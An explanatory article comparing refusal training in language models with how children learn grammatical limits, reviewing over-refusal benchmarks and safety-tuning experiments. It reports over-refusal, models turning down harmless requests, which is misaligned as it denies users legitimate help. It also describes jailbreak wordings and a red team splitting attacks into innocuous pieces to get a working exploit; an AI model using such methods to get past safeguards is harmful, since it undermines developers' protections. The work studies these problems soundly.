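# Learning where refusal boundaries lie from sparse negative feedback

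## Refusal training and its two kinds of error

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Their developers want them to answer nearly every request and refuse the few that are harmful, such as a request for help with a murder. The refusal boundary is the dividing line between the requests a model refuses and those it answers. Developers teach this boundary through examples, relatively few of them harmful, rather than writing it out in full. The model's behaviour on every other request depends on how it generalizes from those examples.

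Children face a similar problem when they learn to speak. They hear many acceptable sentences and get little correction for unacceptable ones, yet they learn what speakers of their language don't say. Psycholinguists have tested explanations of this for decades. No published study appears to apply those explanations to refusal training as a whole, so the comparison is analysis rather than an established result.

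### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since its training text also includes lists of questions. It has also learned dangerous material from that text.

Two further stages turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good responses and adjust the model to make such responses probable. In preference training, the model produces several responses to one request, a person or another model picks the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce responses more like those picked. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common versions of preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback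 uses a reward model, which is a second model that scores responses. Direct preference optimization uses no reward model and treats the choice between responses as a classification problem.

Refusals enter the data at both stages. Safety tuning trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe responses, and in preference data the refusal is the preferred response when the request is harmful. Without such examples, a model that has learned to help will help with most requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 200 unsafe questions to an early version of Mistral 7B, a small open model that its makers had deliberately left unmoderated, and it fully answered 64% of them. The researchers then added a safety-minded system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. Full answers fell to seven out of 200 without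 further training.

### Four requests

"How do I kill my neighbour and get away with it?" is clearly harmful. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a lookalike request, worded like a harmful one although the person only wants to stop a running program. "How do I sort a list in Python?" is ordinary. "Which poisons are hardest to detect in an autopsy?" is borderline, because a crime novelist, a pathology student and a poisoner could all ask it in the same words.

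Answering the first question is an under-refusal. Refusing the second or third is an over-refusal, also called false refusal or exaggerated safety, though refusing the third is much rarer. For the poison question, neither error is defined until someone sets a policy, and two companies could reasonably set different ones.

Researchers often use "borderline" more loosely, for harmless requests that lie close to the boundary. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. They count a refusal as an error whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible, so the shopkeeper should get such an answer. They also concede that refusal is "a false binary", because a model can say something useful about a sensitive subject and still leave out the dangerous part.

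### Counting the errors

Under-refusal is the easier error to count. A tester sends the model a set of harmful requests and records the share it answers. Different sets give similar results. Cui and colleagues wrote 600 toxic prompts, which ranked models in almost the same order as AdvBench, an older and widely used set.

Over-refusal takes more work to measure. Harmless requests drawn at random almost never trigger a refusal, so testers have to write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke) or a figure of speech (killing time). Others involve a harmless target (killing weeds) or a harmless setting (stealing a car in a video game), or ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. They then changed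 a few words in the safe prompts to make 200 unsafe ones, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

OR-Bench is larger because its prompts were generated by models instead of written by hand. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write toxic prompts in ten categories and then rewrite each one as five related but harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and about 80,000 prompts passed. From these, the researchers selected a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

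The researchers estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may still be toxic, or some 1,400 in the full set. Models rightly refuse toxic prompts, so these are more likely than the others to end up in the hard subset. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal in the hard subset could therefore be correct.

Measuring refusal rates also requires deciding which responses count as refusals. Röttger and colleagues read every response themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses but also answers. They then compared their labels with those of two automatic judges. The first, which searched for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", counted a reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences. It put GPT-4's refusal rate on safe prompts at 13.2%, against 8.4% by hand. The second judge, GPT-4,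 read whole responses but missed most partial refusals, and put the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 at 36%, against 59.6% by hand. It also declined to classify 11 responses because their content was too harmful. Both judges still ranked the models in the same order as the human readers did, so automatic scores are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often each one refuses.

Even with perfect judging, a single refusal rate is not very informative. In an invented example, three models each receive 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 100 are lookalikes and 800 are ordinary.

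| Model | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Lookalikes refused (of 100) | Ordinary requests refused (of 800) | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10% |
| C | 99 | 61 | 0 | 16% |

Models A and B have the same overall refusal rate, yet B answers eight times as many harmful requests and refuses eight times as many harmless ones. A tester who looked only at the harmful column would choose C. The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. C refuses 61% of lookalikes but only 6.8% of all 900 harmless requests, because the full set includes ordinary requests, which C rarely refuses.

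### Scores from 2023 to 2025

Early results were much like model C's. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused essentially all of XSTest's unsafe questions, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals of safe questions to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, and most of its errors were on questions about fictional characters' private details.

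Cui and colleagues later tested 32 models and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo followed this pattern. Their refusals on the hard subset of harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of toxic prompts. The correlation across models is not a strict rule, since the GPT-4 family kept over-refusal about as low as that last release while refusing far more of the toxic prompts.

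System prompts had a similar effect on a smaller scale. When Cui and colleagues instructed models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large made a much better trade-off, refusing about 20% more toxic prompts and about 10% more harmless ones.

XSTest has become too easy to be very informative about newer models. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on several benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 67.2% of the OR-Bench prompts, while refusing about 99% of malicious requests. Alibaba's Qwen3, at the same size, refused 4% on XSTest and 30.6% on OR-Bench. The refusal rate on one set of lookalikes is evidently a poor predictor of the rate on another, and Röttger and colleagues had warned that good results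 on XSTest need not generalize. They also found that tiny changes of wording could turn a refusal into an answer.

### Frontier models in late 2026

On single questions, Anthropic's recent models seldom refuse harmless requests and help with at most about one in twenty harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), a report on the model's tests, gives both error measures for five models. Anthropic sent each model clearly harmful requests and sensitive but harmless ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. For the harmful requests, the card reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm, whether or not they contained a refusal. "API" is the interface for programmers, tested here without a system prompt, and claude.ai is the public chat site, which has one.

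| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

The differences between models only partly fit the old trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests and had the lowest share of harmless responses, but Sonnet 5 over-refused most without being the safest, and Mythos 5 did well on both measures. The two rates still rise together within each model, as all four models available on claude.ai gave more harmless responses there than through the API and also over-refused more. The increase in over-refusal is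 now small. For Fable 5.1, it was a third of a percentage point, while the share of harmless responses rose by almost five points.

A keyword judge would have missed some of Fable 5.1's failures. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly and flagged many that discouraged drug use.

These figures come from one company's tests of its own models. The near-zero rates are not comparable to scores on OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains only prompts that other models had already refused. They also do not show steady progress, because Anthropic had already reported an over-refusal rate of 0.08% for the older Claude Opus 4.1, on an earlier version of the tests.

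The trade-off is clearer when models act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. It is clearest in computer security, where attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 22 September.

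All the Fable 5.1 rates above also leave out the effect of classifiers, separate programs that Anthropic uses with its strongest models to check for dangerous content in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the queries that these safeguards caught. It said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Specialists triggered them much more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the switch to the weaker model on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Testers have to choose whether to count a switch as a refusal, and Vals AI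 published its scores both ways.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic still accepts some to keep a wider safety margin. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) continues the two-layer design, with both names referring to one underlying model and Fable 5.2 having the stronger safeguards. Because these safeguards are separate from the model, a user can encounter an over-refusal that the model did not learn.

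### Why harmful examples are sparse

The range of possible requests is far larger than any training set. The single pattern "How do I [verb] a [thing] in [place]?" yields five million questions with 100 verbs, 1,000 things and 50 places. A set of 2,000 harmful examples would cover 0.04% of them, even if every example followed this pattern. Real requests can run to many sentences and follow no fixed pattern.

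Varied harmful examples are also hard to produce. Cui and colleagues could not get toxic prompts from safety-trained models such as GPT-4, so they used Mixtral, whose prompts grew repetitive when they asked for 50 at a time. Some harm is not visible in any single request. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for Anthropic, split attacks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions it obtained a working exploit with a weaker model's help. Adding more safety data helps only partly and can increase over-refusal.

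Each example also carries little information. A refusal paired with "How do I kill a person?" fits several rules: refuse anything containing the word "kill", refuse questions about death, or refuse to help anyone hurt somebody. A second refusal, for "How do I poison a person?", shows that the first rule cannot account for every refusal, but it doesn't settle whether the model should answer a question about killing a Python process.

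## Learning limits without being corrected

Children also have to learn from examples that fit more than one rule. Many English verbs can describe either an event or somebody causing it, as in "the ball rolled" and "the man rolled the ball". A child who has heard enough of these pairs can extend the pattern to new verbs, which is how a three-year-old comes to say "Don't giggle me". Adults say "Don't make me giggle", but the child has probably never heard anyone call the shorter version wrong.

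Psycholinguists call extending a learned pattern to cases it does not cover "overgeneralization", and they call the later narrowing of the pattern "retreat". *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) lists real errors with the children's ages. One child, aged two years and eight months, turned down more grapes because "they just cough me". A five-year-old with a bear-shaped salt shaker asked, "Can I fill some salt into the bear?" *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* (Ambridge, 2012) gives others from the records of the linguist Melissa Bowerman, including "Don't say me that" and a child's threat never to "unhate" somebody. These children can't have been copying adults, who don't say such things, so they were following a rule that was too broad.

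### Baker's problem

In 1979 the linguist C. L. Baker pointed out how hard it is to correct a rule of this kind. English speakers can say "She gave a book to the library" or "She gave the library a book", and "show", "hand" and "teach" also allow both forms. With "donate", "She donated a book to the library" is fine, but most speakers reject "She donated the library a book".

A child who has heard "give", "show" and "hand" used both with and without "to" has good reason to expect the same of "donate". If the child then hears "donate" a hundred times, always with "to", every sentence fits the child's rule, because the rule allows both forms. Hearing more sentences like these will not expose the mistake. A child who made the opposite mistake, and thought "give" always needed "to", would learn otherwise as soon as somebody said "Give me that".

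Children's errors suggest that they form a general rule, rather than avoiding the problem by learning, verb by verb, which forms they have heard. One child said "I said her no" at three years and one month, though no adult had supplied the model. Always choosing "to" wouldn't keep a child from making errors either, because some verbs don't allow it. "Marge refused Homer the beer" is good English, but "Marge refused the beer to Homer" is not.

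### Gold's theorem

Twelve years before Baker's paper, E. Mark Gold proved a general result about learners who get only positive examples. Johnson's *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) sets out the proof and corrects several misreadings of it.

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language that includes every sentence in the language at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit. To learn a class of languages, a single learner must succeed on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences come in.

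A toy class of languages shows the difficulty. Language 1 contains two sentences, "good" and "very good". Language 2 also contains "very very good", Language 3 allows up to three "verys", and so on without end. The class also includes a language called Unlimited, which allows any number of "verys".

Suppose the true language is Language 3 and the learner guesses Unlimited. Every sentence the learner receives has at most three "verys", and Unlimited contains all of those sentences. As in the "donate" problem, no sentence will ever show that the guess is wrong.

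A cautious learner could always guess the smallest language that contains everything heard so far. That works for every numbered language, but it fails for Unlimited. The learner hears four "verys", then nine, then thirty, and keeps raising its guess forever.

A cleverer learner might start cautiously and jump to Unlimited after enough evidence. Gold's proof shows that no rule for when to jump works in every case. A teacher who knows the learner's method can present sentences from Language 1 until the learner settles on it, then move on to Language 2, and so on. If the learner jumps to Unlimited and stays there, the teacher stays with the current language, and the learner is permanently wrong about it. If the learner stops at some numbered language, the teacher stays with the next one up, which the learner never identifies. If the learner follows the teacher upwards forever, the sentences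 add up to the whole of Unlimited, but the learner never settles on it. One of these must happen, so every learner fails on some language in the class.

The difficulty disappears if someone goes through all the possible strings and labels each one good or bad. The learner can guess Unlimited until a bad string appears, and from then on guess the language just below the shortest bad string so far. If the shortest string labeled bad is "very very very very good", the learner ends up at Language 3 and stays there.

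The theorem concerns how the languages in a class relate to one another, not how complex they are. Any single language, however complex, is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. Johnson also stresses that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those with a poor memory or a strong preference for simple rules. The proof would still hold if a "sentence" in Gold's sense included its meaning and the situation in which somebody said it.

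### The argument for built-in limits

Baker's problem and Gold's theorem both came to support an argument that children are born with knowledge of how languages can work. In plain steps, it runs:

1. Children generalize beyond the sentences they have heard.
2. Some of their generalizations are wrong.
3. Adults do not reliably correct the wrong ones.
4. Nothing else in what children hear could correct them.
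5. So the limits must be built into the child.

Children's errors are good evidence that they generalize. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, describes a learner that does not. Given the strings ABD, AC and ACD, it stores paths that produce only those strings, so it never overgeneralizes. A learner that looks for rules might conclude that C can follow A and that B can come before D, and would then also produce ACBD, which may be wrong. Children who say "goed" are plainly doing something like this.

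Children rarely make such errors, though. Ambridge describes a study with unusually dense recordings of children's speech that found no errors like "He giggled me", and Bowerman described errors with the prefix "un-" as "one-time errors". In most of these cases, then, most children have few errors to unlearn. The main puzzle is how they avoid such errors while still using new verbs in new ways. Ambridge and colleagues point out that it remains even for a child who never makes an error.

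The claim that some generalizations are wrong is also safe, if "wrong" can come in degrees. Researchers in this field often ask people to rate sentences on a five-point scale, and some errors get much lower ratings than others. So children aren't learning a perfectly sharp line between good and bad sentences, but neither the toy languages nor Gold's definitions allow for a sentence that is only slightly bad.

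The dispute is about the other two premises.

### How adults respond to errors

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published the classic finding on correction, based on recordings of American children talking with their parents. The parents' approval or disapproval depended on whether the child's statement was true and hardly at all on its grammar. When a girl said of her mother "He a girl", her mother agreed. When a child gave the wrong day for a television programme in a well-formed sentence, the parent said "no". Both replies would have misled a child who took approval as a guide to grammar.

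Explicit correction can fail even when a parent persists. In an exchange that David McNeill recorded in the 1960s and MacWhinney reprints, a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother asks for "Nobody likes me" instead. They repeat this eight times. Finally the mother tells the child to listen carefully, and the child says "Nobody don't likes me". The child had noticed the "s" on "likes" but still used the double negative.

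Much correction is less direct than this. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) studied reformulations, in which an adult says back what the child seems to have meant, but in the usual form. They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and reformulated more often with the younger children, who made more errors.

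The children seemed to notice the reformulations. They sometimes repeated the corrected part or said "yeah" or "uh-huh" before going on, and they rejected reformulations that got their meaning wrong. Ambridge quotes an example from Chouinard and Clark in which Abe, aged two, says "the plant didn't cried", and his father asks whether the plant cried. Abe says no. His father tries "the plant didn't cry", and Abe accepts it. Abe could reject the wrong paraphrase and accept the right one because he was comparing his father's sentences with what he meant to say.

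Ten years earlier, Marcus (1993) had argued in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that feedback of this kind is too weak to matter. Parents also rephrase grammatical sentences and let many ungrammatical ones pass, so a single reply is an unreliable sign of an error. Marcus calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain from such feedback that it was ungrammatical.

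A made-up example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a parent rephrases 30% of a child's bad sentences and 15% of the good ones. One rephrasing doubles the odds that the sentence was bad. A reply without rephrasing lowers them by a bit less than a fifth, but most replies are of this sort even when the sentence is bad, so the two effects nearly cancel. Starting from even odds, the child would need to repeat a bad sentence about 64 times on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 that it was bad. Children don't repeat a sentence like "Don't giggle me" that many times while keeping track of the replies.

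Marcus also objected that no kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. He added that some of the apparent feedback may come from the way researchers sort replies. Parents' own speech is nearly all grammatical, so a parent who repeats a child's exact words will nearly always be repeating a grammatical sentence, whether or not the parent means it as feedback.

The later evidence weakens the 85-repetition figure more than it weakens the point about coverage. Marcus's calculation applies to a child who uses replies as a statistical signal about a whole sentence. In Chouinard and Clark's account, the adult's version keeps the child's meaning but changes the form, so the difference shows the child where the error is, and a single exchange may be enough. Data from five children can't show that every child gets such replies, however. A pattern in parents' replies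 could also help a child even if parents never intended it as feedback, which weakens the objection about sorting.

Correction doesn't fully explain how people learn which sentences are wrong. Ambridge points out that adults reject sentences that nobody can ever have corrected. When told that "tam" is a new verb for laughing in a particular way, they judge "The funny clown tammed Lisa" to be bad English. They also reject errors with rare verbs, such as "The funny clown chuckled Lisa". Reformulations probably help a great deal with common errors like "hitted", but they can't account for judgments about a verb someone has just learned.

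### Evidence other than correction

Children can learn from what people don't say, so the claim that nothing else could correct them is the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Johnson quotes, suggests that children predict what they are about to hear and treat a failed prediction as a sign that the rule behind it was wrong. In the "donate" case, a child who expects both forms but hears a hundred sentences with "to" has reason to suspect that the other form isn't possible, because somebody would probably have used it by now if it were.

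This is indirect negative evidence, and psycholinguists disagree about what counts as such evidence. On the entrenchment hypothesis, every familiar use of a verb is evidence against uses the child has not heard, while on the preemption hypothesis, only a competing form with nearly the same meaning is. *The retreat from overgeneralization in child language acquisition* (Ambridge, Pine and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the experiments and found support for both. It also found that children gradually learn which meanings fit which patterns, and it left some role for adult feedback. Knowledge of meaning could explain the judgments about "tam", since "laugh", "giggle" and "chuckle" all behave the same way.

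Learners may also have more positive evidence than a quick search suggests, depending on which examples they can recognize as relevant. Linguists once thought that children hardly ever hear sentences like "It may have been raining", because a search of a million sentences had found none. MacWhinney searched about three million sentences from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children, and found "may have been" only 5 times, but "would have been" 70 times, "might have been" 27 times and "could have been" 24 times. A child who recognizes that these words work alike can learn from all of these examples.

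Gold's theorem does not support the premise. Johnson points out that indirect negative evidence solves Baker's kind of problem but does not get around the theorem. In the toy class, a learner could drop Unlimited after a thousand sentences without a fourth "very", and would do well with most speakers. But Gold's teacher can withhold the fourth "very" until sentence 1,001, the fifth until much later, and so on, so the theorem also applies to learners who pay attention to absences.

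Gold's learner can take as long as it likes, but it must get the language exactly right for every possible ordering of the sentences. Children only need to succeed with normal speakers, and their language can differ slightly from their parents'. But they have to finish in a few years, or about 4,280,000 sentences by an estimate Johnson cites. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the other. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't affect the ordinary use of calculators.

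So the argument does not show that knowledge of grammar is built in. Something has to be built in, because any learner that goes beyond its examples must prefer some rules to others. Marcus concluded that children need internal mechanisms to unlearn their errors, and that may well be right. But a tendency to doubt a rule when what it predicts keeps failing to appear would arguably be such a mechanism, and it would work just as well for learning about dogs or the weather.

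### Two ways to read refusal training

The parallel with refusal training comes from analysis, not experiment. It can be drawn in two ways, with either answering or refusing as the general pattern.

| | Children's verbs | Helping as the rule | Refusing as the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | A verb for an event can also take an object | Answer the request | Refuse the request |
| Positive examples | "The man rolled the ball" | Requests with helpful answers | Harmful requests with refusals |
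| Overgeneralization | "Don't giggle me" | Under-refusal | Over-refusal |
| Missing evidence | Any sign that "giggle me" is wrong | Refusals of most kinds of harmful request | Answers to most lookalike requests |

If helping is the rule, a model first learns from a great many examples to answer requests. Suppose a user asks, "Write a text to my grandmother, as if from her bank, asking for her PIN." The model has seen good answers to requests for texts, emails and letters of every kind, and this request fits the pattern. Adding ten thousand more helpful letters to the training data would not teach it to refuse, just as hearing "donate books to the library" does not teach a learner that "donate the library books" is wrong. The absence of fake bank messages from the data is also hard to interpret, because the developers may have left them out as harmful or may not have thought of them.

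The unmoderated Mistral 7B behaved much as this reading would predict. It had learned to help without being taught when to refuse, and it answered most of XSTest's unsafe questions.

If refusing is the rule, the order is reversed, because the model can already answer questions and safety tuning introduces refusal as the new pattern. Suppose the tuning examples include refusals to explain how to blow up a bridge, a car and a school. A rule against explaining how to blow things up fits all three, but it could also lead the model to refuse a user who asks, "How do I blow up a photo to poster size?" A fourth refusal, about an airport, would fit the same rule. An answered request in which "blow up" means something harmless could show that the rule is too broad. Ordinary training data may contain very few of these, since most harmless requests look nothing like harmful ones. Llama 2 refused many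 of XSTest's safe questions, which fits this reading better than the other.

Both readings can be true of one model, and of different stages in its training. Each explains one kind of error and implies that more examples of the learned pattern won't directly correct it. More refusals of bomb questions give a model no direct evidence against refusing the poster question, and more helpful letters give it no direct evidence against writing the bank message. The correction has to come from examples on the other side of the refusal boundary, unless the model can infer from the absence of examples, as probabilistic learners do.

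Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a refusal without marking an answer as wrong, so the refusal is not quite a correction. It is indirect evidence against answering, and it depends on the model treating answering and refusing as alternatives. In preference training, a rater compares an answer with a refusal and picks one. This gives the model direct negative evidence against the rejected response, which can be a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

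Developers can supply examples from both sides of the boundary, so Gold's theorem doesn't rule out learning it, but the examples still leave gaps. If a learner of the toy languages gets only two labels, one marking two "verys" as good and the other marking fifty as bad, the learner can't tell whether ten are acceptable. A third label, on twenty-five, would roughly halve the gap. Requests vary in topic, wording, purpose and level of detail all at once, rather than along a single line, so a label in one place may leave most of the other gaps as wide as before.

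### Where the comparison fails

Unlike parents, developers can write corrections whenever they like. If testers find that a model refuses the poster question, somebody can add that question with a good answer before the next round of training. A training run can also easily include Marcus's 85 repetitions, which would be an absurd demand on a child. So the shortage of negative evidence, which a child can't avoid, is partly a result of how developers choose to direct their effort. It is harder to know which corrections to write, because developers can't correct an error that nobody has found.

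The costs are different as well. Nobody suffers when a child says "goed", and a child who avoids a perfectly good sentence will find another way to say the same thing. With refusal, one error may help somebody commit a crime and the other usually leaves an innocent person annoyed or without help. This affects where the boundary should be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

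p × H > (1 − p) × R.

If H is 100 times R, this holds whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. A developer with those values of H and R would want a model to refuse a type of request that is harmless 98 times out of 100. Testers would record nearly all of those refusals as over-refusal, even though the model had learned what the developer wanted. A high rate of over-refusal may therefore reflect the developer's policy rather than overgeneralization, and testers can't distinguish the two from refusal rates alone. H and R also vary with the subject. For example, wrongly refusing a question about an overdose could do more damage than most wrong answers.

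Another difference is that users may lie about what they want, whereas parents don't try to trick their children into saying "giggle me". Whether a request is harmful also sometimes depends on the user's plans, while whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on the speaker's. If a novelist and a poisoner ask the same question about undetectable poisons, a model can't learn to tell them apart from any amount of labelled text. A poisoner can also claim to be a novelist, so a detail that makes a request look harmless becomes less reliable once people know it works.

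Deception also weakens some of Johnson's reassurance about Gold's theorem. Children can manage with a language that is only roughly right, because normal conversation seldom reaches the cases where it is wrong. People who want to get past a model's refusals look for the requests where its boundary is wrong. Unlike Gold's teacher, they choose the requests a model faces after training rather than the examples it learned from, but they still make abnormal cases common. A boundary that is right for 99.9% of ordinary requests may therefore still be easy to get around.

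Refusals also carry less information than a parent's reformulation. A parent would usually replace "Don't giggle me" with "Don't make me giggle", and "Don't say me that" with "Don't say that to me". Each error has its own correct form, so the child can see what changed. A model may see the same "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" after requests for a bomb, a fake bank message and a forged prescription. That reply doesn't show which part of the request was the problem, or what an acceptable response to a similar request would be. A refusal that explained the objection and offered something safe would be closer to what Abe's father did, though the model would still have to work out which other requests the explanation covers.

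Finally, there is no single refusal boundary for every model to learn. Ambridge and colleagues' review includes conventionality among the things that may help children, meaning that everybody in a community uses the same form to express many meanings. English speakers largely agree that "giggle me" is wrong, but companies disagree about when a model should give drug doses, and one company may want different behaviour in different products. A hospital's assistant should give the maximum dose of a sedative to a doctor who asks for it, and a homework helper for ten-year-olds probably shouldn't. In Gold's framework, a "sentence" can include its context, so each example could pair a request with a deployment. But this would make the examples even sparser, because a refusal from the homework helper is weak evidence about what the hospital wants. If the training data don't record which product an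 example came from, the model may learn a boundary that suits neither product.

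## What explicit negative feedback teaches, and how much is needed

In the published experiments, a few hundred to a few thousand corrections were usually enough to cut harmful answers substantially. The effect of adding more depended on the model and the choice of examples, and was sometimes harmful.

### The first few hundred refusals

In 2023, many open models had learned to follow instructions with little or no safety tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how much safety tuning was needed to change their behaviour. They started with 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe responses, most of them refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on each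 mixture.

In a manual check, the model trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores from two automatic judges began to fall with 100 added safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the training data. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, even with 2,000 safety examples.

Over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest, and the model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave overly cautious responses to more than half of them. The 20,000 helpful answers in the same training data did not prevent this, which is consistent with the model having learned refusal as the rule. Bianchi and colleagues themselves suspected that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

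The refusals also did not fully carry over from questions to instructions. Some models were trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests reworded as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. So after safety tuning on a few hundred examples, a model can refuse a harmless question about killing weeds but still write some of the guides it should refuse.

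### Thousands of corrections

The LLaMA experiments gave the model examples of good responses but none marked as bad. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does mark bad responses. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and put each into a range of jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 requests.

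The researchers ran the training portion of Egida through four models that had already had some safety training, and kept the requests that each model answered unsafely. They paired the model's own unsafe answer, as the rejected response, with a safe response from a different model, so each pair corrected an error the model had made. They tested the models on topics and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

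Training on all the available pairs reduced the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30%. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 model improved steadily throughout. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics and jailbreaks. The largest runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

In three of the four models, which trained on up to about 6,500 pairs, the refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts stayed fairly stable. The refusal rate of Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four after training, rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000, on both the full benchmark and the hard subset. In further runs with 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of the full benchmark and up to 70% of the hard subset. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate remained stable even with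 100,000 examples.

Those larger runs also included requests from other datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of quantity. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also counted refusals by keyword, which can mistake an apologetic answer for a refusal. Even so, the sharp differences between models are hard to explain as counting errors.

These experiments don't show whether marked errors cause less over-refusal than refusals alone, because none of them ran both methods on the same model with the same requests. LLaMA had trouble with over-refusal at 2,000 examples and most of the Egida models did not, but the Egida models were newer, and the two studies used different harmless prompts and counting methods.

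Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also replaced some of the safety pairs with general preference data. Every mixture they tested produced less safe models than safety pairs alone, and they advise against mixing. But they didn't choose the general data to resemble the harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether matched harmless examples would help.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

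*DataRx*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, deals with a related problem. Training a model further for mathematics, translation or some other task can weaken its existing refusals of harmful requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. The usual remedy is to mix in some safety examples.

The researchers trained three models on each of seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples in total. They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows how often, on average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then gave unsafe responses to harmful test prompts.

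| Safety examples added | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% |
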